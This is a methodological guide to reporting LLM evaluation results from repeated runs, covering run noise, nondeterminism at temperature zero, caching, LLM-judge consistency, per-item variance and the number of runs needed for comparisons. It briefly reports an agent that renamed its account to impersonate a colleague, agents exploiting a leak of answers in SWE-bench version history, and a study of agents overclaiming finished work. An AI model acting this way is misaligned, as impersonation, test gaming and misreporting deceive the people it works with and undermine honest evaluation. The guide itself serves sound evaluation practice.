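# How to Report LLM Evaluation Results from Repeated Runs

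## What repeated runs of an evaluation produce

An evaluation of a large language model (LLM) consists of a set of questions or tasks, a model that attempts them, and a rule for marking the attempts. The result is usually one percentage from a single run. If someone repeats the run without changing anything, the percentage often comes out slightly different, and so does the list of questions the model got right. Repeated runs therefore give a better estimate of the percentage, along with a question-by-question record of what the model does reliably and what it manages only some of the time. Whoever publishes the results has to decide how much of that record to include.

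### Items, runs and configurations

An *item* is one question, task or scenario in the test. A *run* is one complete pass of a model over all the items. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator holds fixed during a run: the model version, the prompt template, the temperature (explained below), any tools the model can call, the surrounding software and the scorer. The *scorer* turns each output into a result, which here is either pass or fail. Pass/fail scoring suits a maths problem with one right answer, or a code fix that must pass automatic checks.

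Terms vary between sources. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task", a scorer a "grader" and one attempt at a task a "trial", so five runs over 100 items make 500 trials. The guide also points out that a test of an "agent" (a model that takes actions over many steps) evaluates the model together with the software that lets it act. Changing that software therefore creates a new configuration, even if the model's name stays the same.

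The results of repeated runs fit in a grid, with one row per item, one column per run, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recorded their data this way when they put 100 simple questions about compass directions to six models, up to 30 times each. The average of a column is that run's score. The average of the run scores is the mean, which equals the total number of passes divided by the number of cells:

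mean = total passes ÷ (items × runs)

The average of an item's row is its *per-item pass rate*, the share of runs in which the model passed that item. Most of the information gained by repeating the evaluation is in these rows, and it is lost if only the run scores are reported.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves. Looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case has probability 0.202, and the rest is split between asking a question and refusing. A decoder that samples from these probabilities will escalate about one time in five. *Temperature* controls how concentrated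 the probabilities are. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2.0. At temperature 0, the software normally takes the top-scoring token.

A model chooses each token based on the text so far, so one differently sampled token can change everything after it. In a chat this may only alter the wording, but an agent can end up sending a different database query, getting different data back, and taking a different next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks and found that repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different solution strategies.

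Repeated runs usually still vary at temperature 0, even though that setting should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and batching. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The model's scores for possible next tokens therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is, even when the prompt is the same.

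Such a shift matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two answers to the same question. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from there. They found that near-ties are common in reasoning models. These models also write out long chains of intermediate steps, so an early change of token can affect more of the text that follows.

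Thinking Machines tested its explanation by sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, before and after removing the suspected cause. The first 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the next one, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. Consistent with this, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that accuracy varied across ten temperature-0 runs of models on hosted services, but they got deterministic results from a small Llama model on their own machines with the usual speed optimizations off. In Thinking Machines' speed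 test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26, which gives a commercial service some reason to keep the standard software.

Evaluators often can't set the temperature to 0. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to 0 wherever they could, but used the providers' defaults for reasoning models, which don't let users control it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the temperature setting.

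Some variation comes from outside the model's own computation. A web page may change between runs, or a tool may time out. A scorer that is a language model may mark the same output differently on different days. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) does not stop a web page from changing. All these causes show up in the grid the same way, as rows that contain both 1s and 0s. An item with such a row is a *mixed item*, and the variation that mixed items cause in the score is *run noise*.

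### A worked example

One invented data set is enough to compute nearly every statistic in common use by hand. An evaluator tests one model in one configuration on 100 items, five times over. The run scores, in ascending order, are 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70. Counting along the rows gives this:

| Runs passed, out of 5 | Number of items | Per-item pass rate | Passes contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 100% | 200 |
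| 4 | 20 | 80% | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 60% | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 330 |

The mean is 330 ÷ (100 × 5), or 66%, and the five run scores average to the same figure.

The model passed 40 of the items in every run and failed 20 in every run. The other 40 items had mixed results and account for all the variation in the score. The model passed between 22 and 30 of these mixed items in each run, so an evaluator who ran the evaluation only once could have reported a score anywhere from 62% to 70%. Even an evaluator lucky enough to get the run that scored exactly 66% could not have known that 26 of the 66 passes were on items the model sometimes fails.

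### The same mean from different models

Two other hypothetical models also average 66% on this test. A steady model passes the same 66 items and fails the same 34 on every run. A coin-flip model has an independent 0.66 chance of passing each item on each run. The last column below shows the expected number of items in each row for the coin-flip model after five runs.

| Runs passed, out of 5 | Example model | Steady model | Coin-flip model (expected) |
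|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 66 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 33.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 34 | 0.5 |

The two models would serve a user very differently. The steady model's owner can find out which 34 items it fails and send that work elsewhere, since retrying those items is pointless. With the coin-flip model, a second attempt is well worth making, but no one can rely on it for any single item. A small number of runs can also make that model look reliable on some items. About a dozen would show five passes out of five through luck alone, although the true chance of passing each is 0.66. The example model, with 40 items at the top of its table and 20 at the bottom, clearly doesn't behave like the coin-flip model, but a few of its 40 perfect scores may well be due to luck.

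Real tests show the same contrast. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, compares two parts of a reasoning benchmark on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One part had word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether a logical argument was valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question and the differences between questions were larger, so that part was closer to the steady pattern, while the logic questions were closer to the coin flip. The two averages did not show this difference. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

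A single run on a fresh set of items can't separate the two models either. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 new items from the same source and runs each model once. The steady model's score now depends on how many of the drawn items it can do, and the coin-flip model's score depends on its tosses. For either model, about 19 scores in 20 would fall between 57 and 75. The evaluator can tell the models apart only by running them repeatedly on the same items.

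### Questions a report may answer

The meaning of a 66% score depends on two choices. The first is whether the reader cares about accuracy on these 100 items or on new items like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication that the NIST announcement introduces, calls accuracy on the existing items benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new items generalized accuracy. The average may be the same for both, but the uncertainty around it is larger for generalized accuracy because another sample of items could have been easier or harder. This extra variation is called *item noise*. The steady model has no run noise but plenty of item noise. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a given benchmark while it remains uncertain which would do better on similar questions.

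Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls run noise "prediction noise" and item noise "data noise", and argues that evaluators can ignore data noise only when they care solely about the specific items in the test. His examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are public and a famous open problem that somebody wants solved. He is surely right about most benchmarks, since nobody needs a model to answer those particular exam questions. But the exceptions can be more ordinary than his examples. Anthropic recommends that teams keep a suite of tasks their agent already handles, to check that an update has broken nothing, and for that purpose the team cares about those specific tasks.

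The other choice concerns how people will use the model. For someone who asks once and uses whatever answer they get, the mean is the right figure. In the example, an item picked at random has a 66% chance of a pass. A customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time, so the better guide is the always-pass rate, based on the 40 items that the example model passed on all five runs. A programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the checks is closer to the ever-pass rate, based on the 80 items passed at least once. The ever-pass rate is useful only if the programmer can reliably tell a good solution from a bad one.

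Finally, a reader may want to know how bad the worst output was. The grid of 1s and 0s doesn't show this, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted customer database both count as 0. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to grade the failures for severity as well as count them.

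## Setting up the runs so that they can be compared

Repeated runs measure run noise only if the evaluator changed nothing between them and no run affected another. Both conditions are easy to break without noticing, and the evaluator has to take most of the precautions before the first run.

### What to hold fixed

The first step is to write down the configuration and decide what, if anything, will differ between runs. Nothing should differ if the goal is to measure run noise, and only the model should differ if the goal is to compare two models. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) count the test scenarios, scoring rubric, sampling settings, number of reruns and judge (a language model that does the scoring) as parts of one measuring instrument. Changing any of these parts creates a new instrument, whose scores shouldn't be compared with the old ones.

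The list should include things people rarely think of as settings. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Microsoft (2026) describes two colleagues who run the same agent test on their own machines and get different scores because of environmental factors that most tests don't account for.

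A model's name doesn't fully specify the configuration either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a DeepSeek model through the reseller OpenRouter, whose default routing spread their requests over 11 providers. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the same temperature and output length limit for all 16 models, but one model accepted no temperature setting, and for two models the length limit differed between halves of the test. They listed the deviations for each model and excluded the two with differing length limits from their pooled statistics.

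If a provider offers a dated version of a model, the evaluator should request it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge, named the exact version in every request, and finished all 17 runs in one day.

### Keeping the runs independent

Runs are independent if, once you know an item's true pass rate, the result of one run on that item doesn't help you predict the next. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume independence. Zhou and colleagues warn that cached replies or a change in how the provider serves the model would break this assumption in their data.

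Caching does the most damage to comparisons between repeated runs. Many evaluation programs store each reply and return it when they see the same prompt again, which saves money when a crashed run restarts. Repeated runs use the same prompts by design, so runs two to five can be copies of run one. If the coin-flip model described earlier passed 66 items on its first run, the cache would give it five scores of 66 and no mixed items, making it indistinguishable from the steady model. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) recommends that programmers specify which parts of a program may reuse a sample and which need a new one. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a research pipeline built on LLM calls, uses the cache to replay a result exactly and tests stability separately with an empty cache.

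Long answers that are identical word for word at a temperature above 0 suggest caching, as do replies that arrive almost instantly. Caching may not show up in the bill. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 12 verdicts in one of their main runs had come from the cache of an earlier spot check, and their software assigns a cached reply the cost of the original request. It's also possible that only some replies come from a cache. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges score the same answers ten times without blocking the provider's cache. Some verdicts changed, so the provider can't have returned stored replies every time, but it may have done so occasionally. Ayyagari therefore treats the measured rates of change as lower bounds, and suggests adding a meaningless random string to each prompt to avoid the cache. Where possible, it is better to switch the cache off, because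 the prompt then stays the same. People who run a model on their own machine should also give each run a different random seed.

Agents also change the environment they work in, which can affect later attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never changed the name back, so a second attempt on the same chat server would begin with a false Alex Turner in the staff directory. Rebuilding the environment from a clean copy before every attempt prevents this. Leftover state tends to make scores rise from one attempt to the next if earlier attempts left useful work behind, and fall if they left a mess. The five scores in the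 worked example are listed in ascending order for convenience. If the evaluator had obtained them in that order, it would be worth checking for leftover state, because five different scores come out in ascending order by chance only once in 120 times.

The model may change partway through the runs. A provider can point an alias, a model name that often ends in "latest", at a new version without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) names silent updates as the greatest threat to reproducibility. The typical sign is an abrupt shift in scores from one level to another on some date. Rao and Callison-Burch used an alias for one scorer in their main runs and did not log which version it pointed to. They did log the version in a separate stability study on the same day, and all 2,250 requests reached the same one, so a change during the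 main runs is unlikely.

When comparing two models, it helps to alternate their runs so that a change in the service is less likely to affect only one of them. Adding new runs to old ones is also risky, because the service may have changed between them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether six reruns would give different results from three. It used a new set of three, collected alongside the six, because the models might have changed since the original test.

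The last failure comes from the evaluator. Suppose someone repeats only the items that the model failed and counts a pass on either attempt. Taking the per-item pass rates in the worked example as true chances, the expected score rises from 66 to 74:

40 + (20 × 0.96) + (10 × 0.84) + (10 × 0.64) = 74

The model hasn't improved. The 74 is a fair estimate of how many items it can solve within two attempts, but it isn't comparable to another model's score from one attempt. In the log, this practice appears as extra attempts that all follow a failure. Retrying is fine when no answer came back. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which used LLMs to simulate survey respondents, allowed retries only after failures of the connection or the model software, and at most two.

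### What to log and what to decide in advance

The run scores alone are not enough to find any of these problems. The evaluator needs a record for every item in every run.

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Item, run and attempt number | Extra attempts after failures |
| Start and finish times | Trends over time, cached replies |
| Model version and provider, as returned by the server | A change of model or server |
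| Full prompt, settings and random seed | Accidental changes to the configuration |
| Full output, with any tool calls | Copied answers, leftover state |
| Reason the output ended, and any error | Crashes that look like wrong answers |
| Scorer version, verdict and explanation | Changes in the scoring |

Error records matter because a failed call can look like a real result. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs by one system, a provider's content filter had crashed the agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the scoring code counted three empty replies from a judge as "unmet" because it did not check for the error recorded beside them. Times also matter, because they can be used to check for drift. Zhou and colleagues could not do this because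 they sent all five runs of each problem in one batch and never learned the order in which the provider processed them.

NIST points out that outsiders can also use saved transcripts to confirm that conditions stayed the same. After people discovered a loophole that let agents find answers in a project's version history, they could check the public logs of SWE-bench, a software repair test, to see which results it had affected.

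Before looking at any results, the evaluator should fix the number of runs (see "How much the score moves from run to run") and the rules for excluding data. An evaluator who decides these later may be tempted to stop after a good run or find a reason to discard a bad one. Ayyagari set a rule in advance to abandon the experiment if more than 1% of the verdicts in the first rerun, or 0.5% in later ones, could not be read by the software. When one model did not reply to five requests about one problem, Zhou and colleagues dropped that problem for every model, which changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points. Unreadable outputs need their own rule (see "Outputs that cannot be scored").

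Even a written plan can fail to specify what counts as success. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) preregistered a prediction that LLM judges would beat a benchmark based on human essay markers, but did not say on how many of the four essay sets a judge had to beat it. The best judge did so on one. The paper disclosed both possible readings and counted the prediction as unsupported.

### Separating the scorer from the model

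If an LLM judge marks the outputs, judging errors may be the reason an item passes in some runs and fails in others. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of good outputs at random would give at least one fail to nearly one in ten items whose five outputs are all good (1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%).

Two sets of scores are enough to separate the two sources. First, the evaluator saves the outputs of one run and has the judge score them several times. The model's answers are fixed, so any variation comes from the judge. Then the evaluator runs the model afresh several times and has the judge score each new output once. Variation in these scores comes from both. If the two sources are independent, their variances (a measure of spread based on squared distances from the mean) add up:

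variance across fresh runs = variance from the model + variance from the scorer

The fresh runs in the worked example scored 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70, a variance of 10. Suppose a judge gave those scores, then rescored the saved outputs of the 66 run five times and gave 65, 66, 66, 66 and 67. The rescores have a variance of 0.5, so the judge accounts for about 5% of the total variance and the model for the rest. These figures are rough because there are so few scores. Rescoring the outputs of several runs and averaging the variances would be better.

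Conversation tests may have a third source of variation, a model that plays the user and asks the questions. Gautam and colleagues combined different tested models, questioners and judges, and estimated how much of the variation each explained after allowing for the other two. The estimates were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge, and they need not add up to 1. The judge estimate reflects differences between judge models, which repeated scoring by a single judge would not reveal.

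Automatic checks can also vary a little. In the coding test that Zhou and colleagues used, 7.3% of attempts failed because they ran too long, and the same code can finish within a time limit on one run and exceed it on another.

### How well LLM judges repeat themselves

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry exams four times. For each exam, the model made 28 yes/no decisions, such as whether the student had reached a certain result, and ordinary software added up the points. Of the 12,180 decisions per run, 97.07% came out the same all four times. Agreement was lowest, at 88.3%, on a criterion in an open-ended proof, where the model had to decide whether the student had argued enough.

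Other researchers have used the same design on model outputs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to verdicts on whether agents admitted to leaving work unfinished, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) to scores of how well aligned a model's answers were. The older *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives much lower figures.

| Study | Judge | What it scored | Times scored | Same every time | Two scorings agree |
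|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaus and Ronval | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12,180 exam criteria | 4 | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Jev | 819 chemistry criteria | 5 | 96.7–97.1% | |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Alignment scores | 3 | 94% | |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 774 agent runs | 8 | 91.1% | |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 rubric criteria | 2 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
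| *Rating Roulette* | Qwen 3 | MT-Bench answers | 3 | 61.3% | |
| Ayyagari | Four judges | Pairs of answers | 10 | | 90.3–99.9% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | About 500 pairs of answers | 3 | | 78.8% |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable. More scorings give a judge more chances to change its verdict, so 91.1% over eight is a better result than it looks beside 94% over three. Part of the gap is probably also due to what each study compared and counted. Yorke compared two closely matched models and counted even a small move from a tie to a narrow win as a change, whereas Ayyagari mostly compared recent models with much older ones.

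Unlike a typical LLM judge, Jev is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Using these probabilities, Rao and Callison-Burch found that its verdicts changed over five passes only in cases where the average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of 0.5. LLM judges show a similar pattern. In the exam study, 23 of the 435 students passed on some runs and failed on others, and those 23 had an average score of 19.88 against a pass mark of 20. Yorke found that rerunning the judge changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run, but only about 5% of those with the widest margins.

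Changes of this kind can largely cancel out in the overall score. Between Yorke's first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, and the overall score moved by only about a point. A judge can therefore be consistent enough for run scores but not for per-item pass rates.

Temperature has a large effect on a judge's consistency. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Luna, which repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 criteria, runs only at temperature 1.

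### Repeatable but wrong

A judge can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that essay judges were precise but too harsh or too lenient, each in its own way, so averaging more scores made the result more precise without correcting the error. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check 320 texts against a list of requirements, 90 times each. Their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but when the requirement was a word limit, the word counts the judges gave as their reason could agree as little as 19% of the time. Shergadwala recommends leaving word counts to ordinary code.

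Choosing the most repeatable setup can make an evaluation worse. When Yorke prompted the judge to give its verdict without reasoning, and dropped some other instructions, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so much of the gain in repeatability may come from the judge calling more ties.

Adding a second judge gives only limited protection against errors, because LLM judges can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors that Jev made with the most confidence and found that LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

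The better test is to compare the judge with people on a sample of the same outputs. In the exam study, two runs of the judge differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, while the judge and the human markers differed by about 1.9. But when Schaus and Ronval checked the largest disagreements, they found several cases where a marker had clicked the wrong box, including one that gave full marks to a blank answer.

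## How much the score moves from run to run

The simplest ways to report run noise are the standard deviation and the range of the run scores. An evaluator who has kept the results for each item can estimate the standard deviation much more accurately from the same runs.

### Standard deviation and range

The *standard deviation* (SD) is, roughly, the typical distance between a run score and the mean. The scores in the worked example lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points from their mean of 66. To get the SD, square those distances, add them up, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root:

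SD = √((16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) ÷ 4) = √10 = 3.2 points

The distances are measured from the five scores' own mean, which tends to be closer to the scores than the true mean is. Dividing by 4 instead of 5 corrects for this.

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest, here 70 − 62 = 8 points. It is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of runs, because adding a run can only widen it or leave it unchanged. The table shows the average range if run scores follow a bell curve.

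| Runs | Expected range, in SDs | Expected range when the SD is 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 11.8 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 14.2 |

Ranges from studies with different numbers of runs therefore can't be compared. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, a range of 18.9 points. The SD was 5.4 points. With only five runs, the expected range would have been about 12.6 points, which is closer to the 8 points in the worked example.

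The SD has no such tendency to grow, but an estimate from a few runs is unreliable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents optimise programs, reports SDs from 0.55 to 3.87 points for eight agents with three runs each. If all eight had the same true SD, the largest measured SD would still be at least seven times the smallest about one time in three, so this gap doesn't show that some agents are more erratic than others. Even with five runs, the measured SD is typically off by about a third.

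### A better estimate from the item results

The item results contain much more information about run noise than the run scores do. If a model passes an item with probability p, the variance of its result on that item is p × (1 − p). This is 0 for an item the model always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. With p estimated from R runs, the result needs multiplying by R ÷ (R − 1), the same correction as before. Zhou and colleagues use this version, which gives the following for the worked example:

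| Runs passed, out of 5 | Number of items | p × (1 − p) | After correction (× 5/4) | Total for these items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | | 10 |

The mean per-item variance is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10. If the items' results within a run are independent, their variances add up, so the number of passes in a run has a variance of 10. The score is that number divided by the number of items, which means dividing the variance by the number of items squared. This comes to the same thing as:

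variance of a run score = mean per-item variance ÷ number of items = 0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.001

The square root is 0.032, or 3.2 points again. The two methods match exactly only because the example is invented. On real data they would usually differ, and the per-item figure would be better because it draws on 500 results instead of five scores.

Wang measured the advantage by simulating 10,000 data sets of 100 items and five runs, in which every result was a fair coin toss. For each one, he estimated the variance from the five run scores and from the per-item results. The run-score estimates had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimates, so their typical error was about 22 times as large. The variance ratio was this large because every item had a pass rate of exactly one half. With the pass rates in the worked example, it would be about 70, and the typical error would be between eight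 and nine times as large. Using the per-item estimate there still reduces the error in the SD from about a third to about 4%.

With only two runs, the method's estimate of the variance of the number of passes is half the number of items whose result changed. If 20 of 100 items changed, the variance is 10 and the SD of the score is 3.2 percentage points.

A more accurate SD also helps predict the mean score of a rerun. Blackwell and colleagues report a *prediction interval*, the range in which the mean of a repeated study should fall 95% of the time. For another five runs of the worked example, their formula gives 60.4 to 71.6. It uses a large multiplier, 2.78, because an SD estimated from only five scores is so uncertain. With the per-item SD, the multiplier can be the usual 1.96, which narrows the interval to 62.1 to 69.9.

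It is a mistake to calculate run noise by putting the overall score into the coin-toss formula instead of using the item results. For a score of 66% on 100 items, the formula gives √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 100), or 4.7 points. That is correct for the coin-flip model described earlier, but too high for the example model and for the steady model, which has no run noise. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) compares the two calculations for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. Only 35 tasks had mixed results across the eight attempts. The SD of a session's score was 1.01 points by the per-item method and 1.75 by the coin-toss formula. The agent solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. That difference is consistent with the smaller SD, but one pair of sessions is a weak test.

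The coin-toss formula also hides differences in how much models' scores vary from run to run. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, it gives a run SD of about 5 points for both Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 99 coding problems. The mean per-item variance was 0.011 for Qwen-Turbo and 0.087 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which imply run SDs of 1.1 and 3.0 points.

Scores that allow partial credit can vary less between runs than pass rates do. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests the operation of particle physics software, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks. The average score had an SD of about 1.3 points, while the number of tasks passed had an SD of 0.94, or 3.4 points on the pass rate. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding agent gave an SD of 0.94 on a 100-point quality index. Formal pass/fail checks accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance, and 16 of the 32 test scenarios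 had mixed results on those checks. Evaluators who publish both kinds of score should report an SD for each.

### When items pass or fail together

The per-item method fails when something affects many items in the same run. In an extreme case, a model might pass all 100 items on half its runs and none on the others, perhaps because a tool server keeps going down. Each item has a pass rate of one half, so the per-item method gives an SD of 5 points, when the true SD is 50.

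Computing resources alone changed the score by 6 points in Anthropic's tests, so a server that is busier during some runs than others could change the results on many items at once. Wang notes that the method suits runs that sample each answer separately, but not comparisons between copies of a model trained with different random seeds, because a training seed affects all of a copy's answers.

The evaluator can check for this by computing the variance both ways. The ratio of the two, multiplied by the number of runs minus one, is a standard statistic called Cochran's Q:

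Q = (runs − 1) × variance of the run scores ÷ variance from the per-item method

If items are independent, Q averages one less than the number of runs. In the worked example, Q is 4 × 10 ÷ 10 = 4, which is the expected value. With five runs, Q exceeds 9.5 by chance only about one time in 20, so the SD of the run scores is good evidence of a problem only if it is at least about one and a half times the per-item SD. Zhou and colleagues added up Q over 14 models and got 42.7 with one prompt and 53.8 with another. The expected total was 56, so they had no sign of a problem. The check can't detect a cache that returns the same reply on every run, because such a cache lowers both variances.

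The results of LiveMCPBench tasks may be correlated. If the 95 tasks were independent, a mean of 69.4% would limit the SD to 4.7 points, but the measured SD was 5.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. However, the 4.7 assumes that every task has the same pass rate, and a realistic mix of easy and hard tasks would lower the limit. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the spread partly to a scorer that writes new marking criteria for each task on every run. This adds noise to each task separately, so it would not by itself make tasks pass or fail together. When Q is too high, the evaluator should report the SD of the run scores and do more runs.

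### Run noise in coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of run noise in agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by automatic tests, and combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model acts) and two temperatures (the recommended one and 0). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

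The gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting, and the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. For example, Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. Someone who ran it once before and once after a change to the scaffold that had no effect could easily have reported an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The SDs were 1.0 to 1.8 points, and none of the six pairs of model and scaffold had a lower SD at 0 than at the recommended temperature. (The abstract gives the SDs at temperature 0 as above 1.5 points, which is true of only three of the six.) Some SDs were higher at 0, but ten runs are too few to show that those increases are real. The average score did change for one model, DeepSWE-preview, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on one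 scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% on the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get steadier scores may therefore measure a much weaker agent without reducing the noise.

In 2024, Blackwell and colleagues advised using temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and found that with these settings more than three repeats were rarely needed to get a prediction interval 1 point wide. Their questions had one-word answers, such as "north". An agent writes thousands of tokens, so its runs have many more chances to diverge.

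Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one temperature-0 example, two attempts to add a feature to the web framework Django were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. How early attempts diverge doesn't measure how much the score varies between runs, though, because two attempts can differ from the fifth token onwards and both pass.

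### How many runs a comparison needs

The SD determines how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a difference between two models. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Averaging n runs divides the variance by n, so the difference between two models' averages has an SD of σ × √(2 ÷ n), where σ is the SD of a single run. The usual test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time, requires the observed difference to exceed 1.96 of these SDs. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference d must be 0.84 SDs larger still, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives the number of runs for each model:

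n = 2 × (2.80 × σ ÷ d)²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median SD of 1.5 points. With that SD, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 ÷ 2)² = 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs of each model. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The worked example has a larger SD and would need 40 runs of each model to detect a 2-point difference. With five runs of each, it could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

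Many published improvements are small by this standard. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on agent evolution, in which software improves an agent's scaffold. The median margin was 3.4 points, and a quarter were 1.2 points or less. Detecting a 3.4-point margin would take 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Detecting a 1.2-point margin would take 33 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 181 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each run repeats the whole improvement process, so the noise includes differences between the scaffolds it produces.

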